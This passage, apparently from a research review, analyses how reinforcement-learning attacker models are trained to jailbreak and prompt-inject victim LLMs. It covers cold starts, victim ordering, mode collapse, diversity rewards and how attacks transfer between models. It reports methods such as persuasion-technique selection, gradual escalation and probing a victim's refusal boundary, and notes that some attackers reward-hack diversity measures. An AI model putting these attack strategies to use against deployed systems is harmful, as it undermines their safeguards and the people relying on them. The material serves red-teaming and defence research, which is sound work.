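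Yin and colleagues therefore require every stage to begin with some successes. To check this, they freeze the attacker after each stage and run it against the candidates for the next one, which takes little compute. The next victim is the most robust model on which the attacker succeeds at all. If there is no such model, the procedure stops and reports failure.

In the test on Terra, the attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano made ten attempts at each of the 180 GitHub cases and failed all 1,800 times. The attacker that had also trained on Luna had an ASR@1 of 1.9% and an ASR@10 of 6.1%. The final scores are weaker evidence for the rule than these results, because the three-stage attacker had an extra stage of training, which might have helped regardless of the order.

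The attacker still had very little training signal at the start of the successful Terra stage. A group of eight attempts is no more likely to contain a success than a group of ten, so at most about 6% of groups of eight would have been informative. Training nevertheless raised the attacker's ASR@10 on Terra to 45.0% across the full benchmark.

GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the family, was too expensive to use in a training stage. The attacker trained on Terra, with no training on Sol, had an ASR@10 of 7.3% against Sol and 16.7% on the GitHub cases. By the rule, a Sol stage should be possible, though nobody has shown how well it would work. The same attacker also had some success against models from other companies.

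### Is the attacker simply too weak?

A competing explanation for the cold start is that a small model cannot jailbreak a much more capable one. The main evidence comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), which tested four jailbreak methods on more than 600 pairs of attacker and victim. The attackers were open models whose safety training the researchers had removed so that they would not refuse to attack. Each attack could take up to 25 attempts, and the researchers kept the result of the best method for each pair.

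They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Success fell sharply once the victim scored higher than the attacker. Their typical curve, the median over most of the victims, is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × δ − 0.79

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), and δ is the logit of the attacker's test score minus the logit of the victim's. An attacker that scores 60% should succeed about 31% of the time against a victim that also scores 60%. Against a victim that scores 80%, this drops to 8%, and against one that scores 90%, to 2%. The curve is not a law for every model, since four early Llama models were far more robust than their test scores would suggest. At the largest gaps, no attacker exceeded 20%.

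A 4-billion-parameter attacker is far less capable than GPT-5.6, and Yin and colleagues' results before training fit the curve. The untrained attacker failed in every attempt on Luna and Terra in AgentDojo, another injection benchmark. After the staged training, an attacker of the same size reached 93.8% and 45.0% on AgentDyn. Practice at writing injections is unlikely to have made it much better at general knowledge questions, so the capability gap probably stayed about as wide while the success rate rose from zero.

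The comparison is not exact, because Panfilov and colleagues studied jailbreaks and Yin and colleagues studied prompt injection. But Wen and colleagues also trained their 8-billion-parameter attacker on jailbreaks, and it succeeded on 99% of a standard set of harmful requests against GPT-4o and 97% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without that training, an attacker of this size should do far worse against models so much more capable than it is.

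The mismatch probably arises because the attackers used to produce the curve had frozen weights and started each harmful request from scratch. Panfilov and colleagues warn that their curve may not hold if training turns a weak model into a much stronger attacker. The capability gap thus seems to predict how well an attacker performs before training, and so how likely a cold start is, but it does not limit what the attacker can learn once it has a few successes.

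### What a failed training run shows

Luna is the clearest example of how a failed run can mislead. A developer who saw only the 0% success rate from direct training could have mistaken Luna for a very secure model.

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *Heads of Security* while testing their defence of the same name, which limits how much attention a model pays to text from untrusted sources. They applied it to gpt-oss-20b and trained attackers with the RL-Hammer method. An attacker trained on the defended model succeeded on 2.6% of new InjecAgent cases. An attacker trained on gpt-oss-20b with a weaker defence succeeded on 10.0% of the same cases against the stronger defence, which it had not encountered in training. Shilov and colleagues think the first attacker probably had too few successes to learn from. Its success rate on its main victim in training was 3.2%,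 compared with 80.2% for the other attacker.

Training against an easier setting of the same victim can also produce a stronger attacker. Gpt-oss-20b can be set to reason more or less before it acts, and the defended version is easier to attack when it reasons less. An attacker trained against the low setting succeeded in 36% of cases at that setting, while one trained against the medium setting succeeded in 8% of cases at the low setting.

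Even the 10% figure understates what an adversary could do. An attack with access to the model's weights, searching separately for each case, succeeded on half of the same InjecAgent cases, though it needed more than three times as much computing power as it did without the defence. Attackers trained only through queries had therefore missed many of the remaining weaknesses.

Choosing a different second victim may also make a failing run succeed. Shilov and colleagues trained an attacker on Luna with RL-Hammer, using gpt-oss-20b as the easier victim, and reached 36%. Yin and colleagues got 0% with the same method when Llama 3.1 8B was the easier victim. The teams also used different benchmarks, of which InjecAgent is the simpler, so the second victim may not be the reason for the gap.

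An attacker can also score low because its training data is narrow. In *PISmith*, an attacker trained on one part of AgentDojo had an ASR@10 of 38% against GPT-5-nano. With the GitHub tasks from AgentDyn added to its training, it reached 75% on the same test.

A failed run is easier to interpret with a record of how many groups were informative. If none were, the run tested little more than the untrained attacker, however many queries it used. Even 1,800 attempts without a success are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.17% (at 95% confidence). At that upper limit, an adversary would average one or two successes per thousand attempts. If many groups were informative and the success rate still levelled off low, the result is better evidence of robustness, but only against that attacker, on those tasks and within that budget.

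## Why does training against one victim narrow the attacker?

An attacker that gets past a cold start and regularly beats its victim can still be narrow, either because it has overfitted to that victim or because mode collapse has left it with only a few kinds of attack. The two failures often occur together. For example, when OpenAI trained attackers against a victim that did not change, the attackers did worse on held-out victims and were also more likely to collapse. But the failures have different causes, and fixing one does not always fix the other.

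### Telling the two failures apart

Researchers detect mode collapse by comparing an attacker's attacks with one another, which takes only one victim. They detect overfitting by comparing the attacker's success on the training victim with its success on other models, which doesn't require reading the attacks. Either problem can occur without the other. An attacker that always uses the same trick has collapsed completely but hasn't overfitted if the trick fools every model, while an attacker with a hundred tricks that all depend on oddities of one model has overfitted without collapsing.

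The bandits in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* show that an attacker can narrow without overfitting much to its victim. The researchers measured narrowing by the average similarity between successful attacks, where identical texts score 1. On Llama-3-70B, random choice of requests and tactics scored 0.262, while the bandit that favours exploiting what works scored 0.352. Despite this modest narrowing, that bandit did almost as well on Mistral-7B as a bandit trained there. A bandit trained on Mistral had narrowed to a similar degree (0.336), but on Llama it fell far short of the bandit trained on Llama. At least in this case, the variety of the attacks on one victim poorly predicted how well the attacker would do on another.

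The degree of narrowing also depends on whether one counts harmful topics or tactics. Against Mistral, the exploiting bandit narrowed its range of topics but still used about 480 different tactics in every 500 successful attacks, compared with about 500 for random choice. The researchers take this as a sign that their victim models have defences against certain classes of request but not necessarily against certain tactics.

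Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine victims with frozen weights, then replayed the successful attacks it had written for each victim against the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the other models, because the attacker had found different strategies for different victims. Although the attack texts were specific to one victim, the attacker had learned to examine the model it faced and adjust, a skill that may well carry over to a model it had not trained against. In preliminary self-play runs with only one victim, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies.

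### A worked example with two victims

Suppose an attacker has two kinds of attack. One exploits a weakness shared by many models and succeeds 60% of the time on victim A and 50% on victim B. The other exploits a weakness specific to A and succeeds 80% of the time on A but 5% on B. Before training, the attacker uses both equally often, so it succeeds 70% of the time on A and 27.5% on B.

The formula for the ideal attacker multiplies the starting probability of each attack by exp(r/β), where r is the attack's success rate and β the strength of the drift penalty. If the attacker trains only on A and β is 0.1, the private attack's lead of 0.2 turns into a factor of exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The attacker then makes 7.4/8.4, or 88%, of its attempts on the private weakness. Its success rates are:

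On A: 0.88 × 80% + 0.12 × 60% = 78%

On B: 0.88 × 5% + 0.12 × 50% = 10%

Training made the attacker 8 points better against A but 17 points worse against B.

Now suppose the reward is the average result on the two victims. The common attack now leads the private one by 0.55 to 0.425. This difference of 0.125 makes it exp(1.25) ≈ 3.5 times as likely as the private attack. The attacker makes 78% of its attempts on the common weakness and succeeds 64% of the time on A and 40% on B. The table adds results for a stronger drift penalty (β = 1) and for no penalty.

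| Reward from | Drift penalty | Attempts on the private weakness | Success on A | Success on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 50% | 70% | 28% |
| A only | β = 1 | 55% | 71% | 25% |
| A only | β = 0.1 | 88% | 78% | 10% |
| A only | None | 100% | 80% | 5% |
| Average of A and B | β = 1 | 47% | 69% | 29% |
| Average of A and B | β = 0.1 | 22% | 64% | 40% |
| Average of A and B | None | 0% | 60% | 50% |

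With no penalty, both attackers collapse onto a single attack. The one trained on A alone gets the worst result on B, and the one trained on both victims gets the best. So a weak penalty causes the collapse, and the choice of victims determines whether the remaining attack transfers.

An attacker can also overfit without collapsing onto one attack. Suppose A has ten private weaknesses instead of one, each with the same success rates as before, and the attacker starts with all eleven attacks equally likely. After training on A with β at 0.1, it spreads 99% of its attempts evenly over the ten private weaknesses. It would score well on measures of variety, but it succeeds 80% of the time on A and only about 6% of the time on B.

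The example assumes that the attacker cannot tell which victim it is facing. An attacker that could test drafts first, as GPT-Red can, might use the private attack on A and the common one on B, and reach success rates of 80% and 50%. The example also assumes that the attacker knows the exact success rates, but a real attacker has to estimate them from samples. Reliably distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 60% one would take roughly 80 attempts with each attack, so a short training run may end well before the attacker reaches the ideal strategy.

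The result also depends on the equal starting odds. If the untrained attacker used the common attack 20 times as often as the private one, 73% of its attempts would still target the common weakness after training on A with β at 0.1, and its success rate on B would be 38%. Starting with a model that already favors common attacks therefore gives some protection against narrowing, but less as β shrinks. Real weaknesses can also fall between common and private, since a quirk that A does not share with B may turn up in a third model.

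### Why training favours a few attacks

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that mode collapse results from the usual objective itself, whichever algorithm is used to optimize it. They studied reinforcement learning with a drift penalty in general and tested their ideas on language models and models that design molecules. One cause is the exponential in the formula. In the two-victim example, lowering β to 0.01 would make the attacker trained on A use the private attack about 485 million times as often as the common one.

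Equal scores do not produce variety either, because the formula keeps equally successful attacks in the proportion that the starting model gave them. An attack that the starting model wrote a thousand times as often as an equally good one will still be a thousand times as common in the ideal attacker. Lowering β does not help the rarer attack, according to the 2026 conference version of the paper. Pass-or-fail judging makes such ties likely, since all attacks that reliably work get the same score. The attack that a trained attacker uses most may therefore depend as much on what the starting model tended to write as on the victim.

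*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that the goal of maximising the average score creates the pressure to collapse. The drift penalty counteracts this pressure but does not remove it, and it needs careful tuning.

Both teams change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the scores of good but rare outputs until the ideal model produces all good outputs equally often. The other method divides each outcome's score by the model's probability of producing it, so the model produces outcomes in proportion to their scores. For the attacker that trains only on A, using the two attacks equally would give success rates of 70% on A and 28% on B, and using them proportionally would give 71% and 24%. Both results on B are much better than the 10% from ordinary training but below the 40% from training on both victims. Keeping several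 attacks in use is a hedge because one of them may work on another victim, but the scores on A contain no information about which one would work on B.

### What a penalty for refusals teaches

He et al. provide direct evidence that feedback from one victim can make an attacker better against that victim but worse against others. They used their method, TRACE, to train multi-turn jailbreak attackers with and without its penalty for messages that the victim refuses. The penalty is larger for early refusals than for late ones. The table shows ASR@1.

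| Training victim | Test victim | Without refusal penalty | With refusal penalty | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5% | 92.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 83.9% | +7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b | 66.2% | 41.4% | −24.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.8% | 48.0% | −20.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.2% | 31.2% | −39.0 |

The penalty helped on the training victim in both cases and hurt on every other model. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so sharing a developer with the training victim did not guarantee that the benefit would carry over.

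A penalty for refusals made the attacker less cautious. It wrote more openly harmful messages in the middle of the conversation, and its conversations averaged 2.89 turns instead of 3.18. He and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit the training victim's own safety boundary, while the attacker trained without the penalty had learned a slower build-up that depended less on the victim.

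A simplified example shows how finer feedback can have this effect. Suppose every message has a bluntness between 0 and 100, victim A refuses anything above 70, and victim B refuses anything above 40. An attacker that receives feedback only on whether the whole conversation succeeded cannot tell which messages were too blunt. It can estimate A's limit only roughly, so it has reason to stay well below it, and some of its messages may stay below 40. An attacker that receives feedback on each refusal can use every message to test the limit. By halving the range each time, it could locate the limit to within one point in seven messages. Blunter messages reach the goal in fewer turns, so this attacker has reason to stay just under 70, where B refuses everything.

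Real victims do differ in this way. Before the main training, He and colleagues ran plain GRPO against three victims and classified the messages in the successful attacks. By the third turn, 56% of the attacker's messages to Qwen were openly unsafe, compared with 41% for Llama 3.1 8B and 18% for gpt-oss-20b. In the fifth and last turn, the share for gpt-oss-20b was still only 46%. An attacker that has adapted to Qwen's tolerance is therefore more openly unsafe in the third turn than successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b are in any turn.

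Finer feedback does not always hurt transfer. TRACE without the refusal penalty also divides credit turn by turn, and uses those records of what succeeded on the particular victim, yet it transferred much better, possibly because its rules reward a gradual build-up. Successful attacks on all three victims generally moved from mild messages to harmful ones, though at different speeds. The refusal penalty rewards learning exactly how fast the attacker can escalate before one particular victim refuses.

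The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The error margins that He and colleagues report for their main results account for the choice of requests and chance variation during testing, but not for differences between training runs. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, those margins are roughly three to six points. The 3.6-point gain on Qwen could therefore be noise, though the penalty also raised same-victim success on average in the main experiment. The losses of 21 to 39 points are much too large to be testing noise, but repeated training runs would be needed to show how much they vary.

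Alternatively, the penalty may have taught the attacker boldness in general rather than the exact position of one victim's boundary, since bold attackers should do worse on any stricter model. He and colleagues describe the move from Qwen to gpt-oss-20b as going from a weaker victim to a stronger one. Testing transfer from gpt-oss-20b to Qwen, with and without the penalty, would help settle the matter. In their wider transfer tests, an attacker trained on gpt-oss-20b succeeded even more often on Qwen than on gpt-oss-20b, which suggests that the direction matters. Under either explanation, the attacker has learned a level of risk that suits its training victim and keeps to it on other models.

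He and colleagues recommend the penalty only for attackers meant for a single model. Even for these attackers, the benefit is limited. Against Qwen, average success rose from 87.8% without the penalty to 90.8% at the most effective strength they tried, but fell to 83.6% at the highest strength.

### Paying the attacker for variety

A more common response to a narrow attacker is to add a reward for variety. In a 2024 study by Beutel and colleagues, an untrained attacker succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo 1% of the time and scored 0.24 for diversity, on a scale where 0 means that all attacks are alike. Plain reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 96% but cut diversity to 0.02.

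To fix this, the researchers had the attacker write a series of attacks for the same goal and rewarded each one for differing from the most similar attack before it. Two attacks on different topics can still follow the same pattern, so the researchers represented each attack as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, removed the part that reflects the goal, and compared the rest, which mostly reflects style. With this reward, the attacker succeeded 79% of the time. Its style diversity score was 0.48, compared with 0.05 after plain reinforcement learning and 0.67 before training. Overall diversity recovered less, to 0.14.

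The attacker regained much of its variety of style, but its success rate fell by 17 points. It also often ignored its assigned goal and aimed for anything that OpenAI's content filter would flag. Only 3% of its attacks met the criterion for the specific goal. The results were better for prompt injections, where the goal's criterion was the only test of success. The trained attacker kept most of its original diversity (0.20, down from 0.23), and its success rate rose from 2% to 35%.

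How well a diversity reward works depends on how well it measures diversity. Beutel and colleagues had to penalise long attacks because the attacker could easily make an attack look different by padding it with arbitrary text. They also tested an earlier method that rewards attacks for being unlike those in previous batches. It scored better on diversity than plain reinforcement learning, but its attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader. Wen and colleagues report the same problem with prompt injections, where attackers tend to "reward-hack" diversity objectives, meaning that they score well on the measure without producing varied attacks.

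The most recent evidence comes from *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026). The Nvidia team wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal described in plain language, including goals not used in training. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on one set of goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, and tested it on both those goals and others.

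On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best attackers trained with reinforcement learning. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks, so greater success does not always mean less variety.

The team then added a diversity reward, which the attacker earned by writing attacks unlike those collected from the untrained model. For an attacker trained against another copy of Qwen3-8B, this slightly reduced success on the training goals but increased success on new goals. Its successful attacks also became more varied than those of the untrained model. The set-up that had worked best without the diversity reward used Google's Gemma 3 12B as the victim. When the researchers added the reward to that set-up, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on its training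 goals. They could not explain the failure and lacked the computing power to investigate further. They suggest that more tuning might fix it, since they had tried only an equal weighting of the two rewards.

A diversity reward can help, but it adds another score that the attacker can exploit and another way for training to fail. Changing the victim can also push the attacker toward more varied attacks. In *Active Attacks*, Yun and colleagues retrain the victim to resist the attacks already found.

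### New goals and new victims

Padmakumar and colleagues found a gain on new goals, which is different from a gain on new victims. A new goal requires the attacker to get a model to do something the attacker hasn't practised, such as leaking data instead of writing malware, while a new victim requires it to get the same behaviour from a different model. An attacker can be good at one without being good at the other.

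He and colleagues' attackers generalized far better to new requests than to new victims. He and colleagues trained them on requests from one collection and tested them on requests from others, so the 92.1% success rate on Qwen was already for new requests. Changing the victim model brought the rate down to 41.4%. However, the new requests were of the same general kind as the training requests, so they were a fairly mild test.

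Padmakumar and colleagues used a harder test, with new goals that ordinary safety datasets seldom cover. The attacker that did best on the training goals raised the success rate on those goals from 34% to 85%, but on the new goals only from 21% to 29%. Success on the training goals was highest after three passes through the data, while success on some new goals peaked earlier, which suggests that the attacker had begun to overfit to the training goals.

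The gap between the two gains partly reflects different measures of success. A language model judged success on the training goals, while garak's detectors, which check the output for specific patterns, judged it on the new ones. On some new goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero because the automatically written instructions no longer matched what the detector checked for.

They also varied the victim, using three models in training and two in testing. On the training goals, attackers trained against other models transferred less well to Gemma 3 12B than to Qwen3-8B. That pattern did not seem to extend to the new goals, so the effect of changing the victim may depend on the attacker's goal. To find out whether a diversity reward reduces overfitting to a victim, researchers would have to keep the goals the same, change the victim, and compare attackers trained with and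 without the reward.

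## How well do attacks learned on one model work on others?

An attacker's success rate against the model it trained on does not show whether it also works on other models, so researchers test it on those too, either by replaying its attacks or by reusing the attacker itself. In most of these tests the attacks remain partly effective, and attackers trained on hard victims do better on other models than attackers trained on easy ones. The size of these effects is harder to establish because many published transfer rates include successes that the attacker would have had without training.

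### Replay compared with reuse

Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from an early version of GPT-Red across nine victims and found that attacks written for one victim did not always work on the others. In *Learning to Inject*, many replayed prompt injections worked on new models. Comparing replay with reuse requires running both tests on the same models, which Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) did on four models in *PsychJail*.

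Their attacker talks with the victim for up to five turns. Before each message, it writes a short analysis of the victim's last reply and picks one of 40 persuasion techniques from social psychology, such as storytelling or logical appeal. The victim sees only the message. The researchers trained one attacker against each of four open models and tested every attacker on all four, using 543 harmful requests that were not in the training data. If a dialogue succeeded on a training victim, they also replayed it on the other three models.

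| Training victim | Success on that victim | Attacker reused on the other three | Dialogues replayed on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 84.3% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.0% | 73.1% | 54.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6% | 57.2% | 41.0% |

Reuse beat replay by 16 to 23 points, and the real gap is wider because the replay test includes only dialogues that had already worked once. If the requests that the attacker had failed on also counted as failures, replay's success rate would fall to roughly 54%, 49%, 51% and 39% of all requests, in the order of the table.

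The advantage of reusing the attacker over replaying its old dialogues probably comes from the later turns. The attacker writes its first message before it sees any output from the victim, so a new opening is no better informed than a replayed one. If anything, the replayed openings are better, since most of the replayed dialogues had succeeded with their first message. But when the new victim refuses, a reused attacker can read the refusal and switch to another technique, while a replayed dialogue continues with messages written in response to the old victim's answers.

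None of the four models was completely new to any of these attackers, because each attacker had first learned to imitate 5,686 dialogues between a much larger model and the four victims. Feng and colleagues did not select only the successful dialogues, because they wanted the attackers to learn the format and not a preference for particular techniques. They do not report how often the attackers succeeded after imitation but before reinforcement learning, so readers cannot tell how much the attackers learned from their training victims and how much they could already do.

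### Subtracting what the attacker could already do

The paper on TRACE, He and colleagues' method for training multi-turn jailbreak attackers, does report the untrained attacker's scores. Its full set of transfer tests covers three victim models and three collections of requests. The table shows ASR@1, averaged over the collections.

| Attacker trained on | Tested on Qwen2.5-7B | Tested on Llama 3.1 8B | Tested on gpt-oss-20b | Average on training victims | Average on held-out victims |
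|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.0% | 23.2% | 20.8% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9% | 41.3% | 42.9% | 90.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 78.4% | 51.2% | 78.4% | 69.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.5% | 57.4% | 80.1% | 80.1% | 72.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B | 89.6% | 87.4% | 84.3% | 85.9% | 89.6% |

(The published table swaps the two averages in the last row, but the text of the paper has them right.)

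The attacker trained on Qwen falls from an average success rate of 90.9% to 42.1% when the victim changes, but part of that gap existed before training. On HarmBench, one of the three collections, training on Qwen raised the attacker's success on Qwen by 43 points, from 44.9% to 87.8%. The same training raised its success on gpt-oss-20b by about 21 points, from 22.6% to 43.2%, so roughly half of the gain carried over.

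That comparison still mixes two victims, and gpt-oss-20b leaves more room for improvement. An attacker trained on gpt-oss-20b itself gains about 60 points there. A fairer measure keeps the test victim fixed:

share of gain retained = (a − u) / (n − u)

Here a is the reused attacker's success rate on the new victim, u is the untrained attacker's rate on the same victim, and n is the rate of an attacker trained on that victim. The share is 0 if training elsewhere was useless and 1 if it was as good as training on the new victim directly. It is negative if training elsewhere made the attacker worse. For the move from Qwen to gpt-oss-20b on HarmBench, the result is 20.6/59.7, or 34%. For all three collections together, the shares are as follows:

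| Attacker trained on | Tested on Qwen2.5-7B | Tested on Llama 3.1 8B | Tested on gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 33% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 100% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91% | 62% | 100% |

Attackers trained on either of the other two models were almost as good against Qwen as the attacker trained on Qwen itself, but the Qwen-trained attacker kept only about a third of the possible gain on those two models. Small differences in this table mean little because the underlying success rates have margins of error of several points.

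The refusal penalty makes the first row harder to interpret, because the earlier experiment showed that it makes an attacker better against its training victim and worse against others. The Qwen-trained attacker's scores on Qwen match those of the runs with the penalty, but the attacker in the last row of the first table trained without it. The scores for the attackers trained on Llama alone and on gpt-oss-20b alone match neither version exactly, so it is unclear whether they trained with the penalty.

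Without the penalty, the Qwen-trained attacker succeeded against gpt-oss-20b 66.2% of the time and kept about three quarters of the possible gain, more than the Llama-trained attacker kept on the same victim. The published table therefore exaggerates how poorly training on Qwen transfers. It also exaggerates the benefit of training on two victims, because the gap between 42.1% and 89.6% is partly due to different reward rules.

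### Does a harder training victim help?

He and colleagues think that a weakly defended training victim exposes only a narrow boundary, and that a better-defended one gives more informative feedback. A weakly defended victim rewards almost any approach, including ones that a better-defended model would refuse, so the attacker doesn't have to find the stronger attacks that would beat such a model.

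In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained jailbreak attackers with GRPO. They chose GPT-4.1 as the training victim because they, too, found that a relatively strong victim led to more effective and more transferable attacks. Their held-out victims were Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, all small open models, so the design tests transfer from a strong victim to weaker ones but not the reverse.

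Averages over held-out victims tend to favour this explanation unfairly. An attacker trained on the hardest model has only easier ones left for its test, while an attacker trained on the easiest has only harder ones. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the Gemma-trained attacker's test included Mistral and Qwen, on which every attacker did well. The Mistral-trained attacker had to face both Llama and Gemma. Comparing attackers on one test victim at a time removes this bias:

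| Attacker trained on | Tested on Llama 3.1 8B | Tested on Gemma 2 9B | Tested on Qwen2.5-7B | Tested on Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.6% | 80.5% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 74.1% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.3% | 69.6% | 93.0% | 88.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.4% | 42.3% | 84.9% | 94.6% |

The pattern still holds. On Llama, the attacker trained on Gemma beats the one trained on Qwen, which beats the one trained on Mistral by 17 points. On Gemma, the attacker trained on Llama does best, and the one trained on Mistral is again far behind. But on the two easy victims, every attacker succeeds at least 84.9% of the time, so the choice of training victim makes little difference.

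The bandits in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* show the same asymmetry. With the exploiting setting, a bandit moved from Mistral-7B to the harder Llama-3-70B kept 46% of the possible gain, while one moved the other way kept 96%.

Park and colleagues found the largest asymmetry. They count a request as broken if any of three conversations succeeds. An attacker trained on Llama 3.1 8B broke only 14% of requests on gpt-oss-20b, while attackers trained on gpt-oss-20b averaged at least 96% across Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. The best of them averaged 98.7%, so it broke at least about 95% of requests on Llama, even if it never failed on the other three.

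Difficulty doesn't fully explain how well attacks transfer. Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b are about equally hard for He and colleagues' untrained attacker, which succeeds 23.2% and 20.8% of the time. If only difficulty mattered, an attacker trained on one should do about as well on the other. But the attackers kept only 62% and 51% of the possible gain, so the two models must block partly different attacks.

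Llama and gpt-oss-20b differ in how they react to an early harmful message. In the successful attacks that He and colleagues collected before their main training, 31% of opening messages to Llama were openly unsafe, compared with 2% of those to gpt-oss-20b. An attacker that has learned to open with such messages on Llama will fail immediately in many conversations with gpt-oss-20b. This does not explain why the attacker trained on gpt-oss-20b transfers poorly to Llama, since a cautious opening should not provoke Llama. That attacker must lack something else that works on Llama, which the study does not identify.

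### Do victims give way to different techniques?

The attackers in *PsychJail* name their technique before each message, so Feng and colleagues could count how often each technique succeeded on each model. They counted only attempts made before the victim had given in. Storytelling succeeded in 63% of these attempts on Qwen, 47% on Gemma and 38% on Llama. Logical appeals succeeded in 53% on Llama and 47% on Qwen. Techniques that appeal to shared values or approval almost never worked on Llama.

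Mistral was vulnerable to the widest range of techniques. Those based on commitment or a relationship, such as asking for a small favour before a large one, accounted for 7.8% of the successful attacks on it and at most 2.5% on any other model. Feng and colleagues say the attacker trained on Mistral transferred worst because it had learned techniques that work mainly on Mistral.

Too few attacks relied on those techniques to explain the whole drop. If all of them had failed on every other model, the attacker's success rate would have fallen from 94.6% to about 87%, but it averaged 57.2% on those models. Most of the loss must therefore involve techniques that also work on other models, such as storytelling. Perhaps the attacker used cruder versions of them because those were enough to succeed against Mistral. Counting techniques by name would not reveal that difference.

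The attacker also chose when to use each technique and never used 13 of the 40, so the counts do not show how a model would respond to a technique the attacker avoided. Later turns also contain harder requests, because the easy ones have already succeeded. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a causal comparison would require trying different techniques at the same point in the same conversation.

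### Held-out victims that are too easy

An attacker can look general because nobody has tested it on a hard model. Park and colleagues report that their Llama-trained attacker averages 98.4% on three held-out victims, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. When they add gpt-oss-20b, a much harder victim, the same attacker's average falls to 77.3%. Even this lower average obscures the most important result, which is 14% on gpt-oss-20b alone.

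Park and colleagues trained four versions of this attacker, each with a different way of dividing credit among the turns of a conversation. One version judged each message only by the victim's immediate reply. Two others also gave credit for later success, one at half weight and the other at full weight. The fourth used the total of the current and all later scores, so the data determined the weights. The table shows the share of requests for which the attack succeeded in at least one of three conversations.

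| Credit for each message | Llama 3.1 8B (training victim) | Qwen, Gemma and Mistral | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of current and later scores | 97.8% | 98.4% | 14.2% |
| Immediate reply, plus later success at full weight | 97.3% | 98.1% | 21.5% |
| Immediate reply, plus later success at half weight | 95.9% | 96.6% | 29.1% |
| Immediate reply only | 90.6% | 87.9% | 28.8% |

The attackers rank in the same order on the three easier models as on the training victim. On gpt-oss-20b, the order is nearly reversed. The version that is best on every other model comes last, with half the success rate of the version that is worst on the others. A researcher who chose among these attackers by their average success on easy held-out models would pick the wrong one for a hard target. Each version was trained only once, so the exact order may not hold up, but results on the easier models clearly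 did not predict the failure on gpt-oss-20b.

The results on gpt-oss-20b also differ sharply between studies. He and colleagues' Llama-trained attacker succeeded in 51% of single conversations, while Park and colleagues' best attacker on Llama reached 14% with three conversations per request. Both teams trained against the same victim, drew harmful requests from the same source, allowed five turns, and used the same classifier to judge the final tests. Transfer between a given pair of models evidently also depends on the attacker and how it learned.

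Speed may be one reason. Park and colleagues add up the judge's scores over all five turns, so an attacker gets a higher total the sooner the victim complies. When their attacker succeeded against Llama, it first did so at turn 1.4 on average. The attackers from He and colleagues tend to build up more slowly, and an attack on gpt-oss-20b rarely recovers from an early refusal. This fits the refusal experiment, where pressure to suit one victim made the attacker bolder and its attacks less transferable. But the two teams also used different starting models, instructions and training judges, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of speed.

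Training on Llama may even have made Park and colleagues' attacker worse against gpt-oss-20b. An untrained attacker tested by He and colleagues, given three conversations per request, succeeded on about 42% of requests against that model, compared with 14% for Park and colleagues' trained attacker. This is only a hint, because the two attackers started from different models. Running Park and colleagues' attacker on gpt-oss-20b before any training would settle the question. If it succeeded on more than 14% of requests, the share of gain retained would be negative.

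Easy victims also make it harder to judge He and colleagues' attacker trained on both gpt-oss-20b and Llama. It averaged 89.6% on Qwen, the highest held-out average in their table. But attackers trained on only one of those two models reached 86.5% and 87.0% on Qwen, and an attacker trained on Qwen itself reached 90.9%. The single-victim attackers already scored so high that the Qwen results can't establish whether training on a second victim made the attacker much more general.

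### Does a stronger attacker transfer better?

Park and colleagues repeated their training against Llama with two starting models, the older Qwen2.5-3B and the newer Qwen3-4B. Using the total of current and later scores, the older model reached a success rate of 90.1% on Llama and an average of 88.8% on the held-out victims, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. The newer model reached 97.8% on Llama and averaged 98.4% on the held-out victims. Most of the improvement on the held-out victims came from Gemma, where success rose from 77.5% to 96.1%.

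A stronger starting model thus helps on new victims, but here it helped almost as much on the training victim. The gap in success rate between the training victim and new victims was already small with the weaker attacker. So the experiment shows that stronger attackers succeed more often in general, but gives little evidence about whether they overfit less. The weaker attackers have no published results on gpt-oss-20b, the only victim on which overfitting was obvious.

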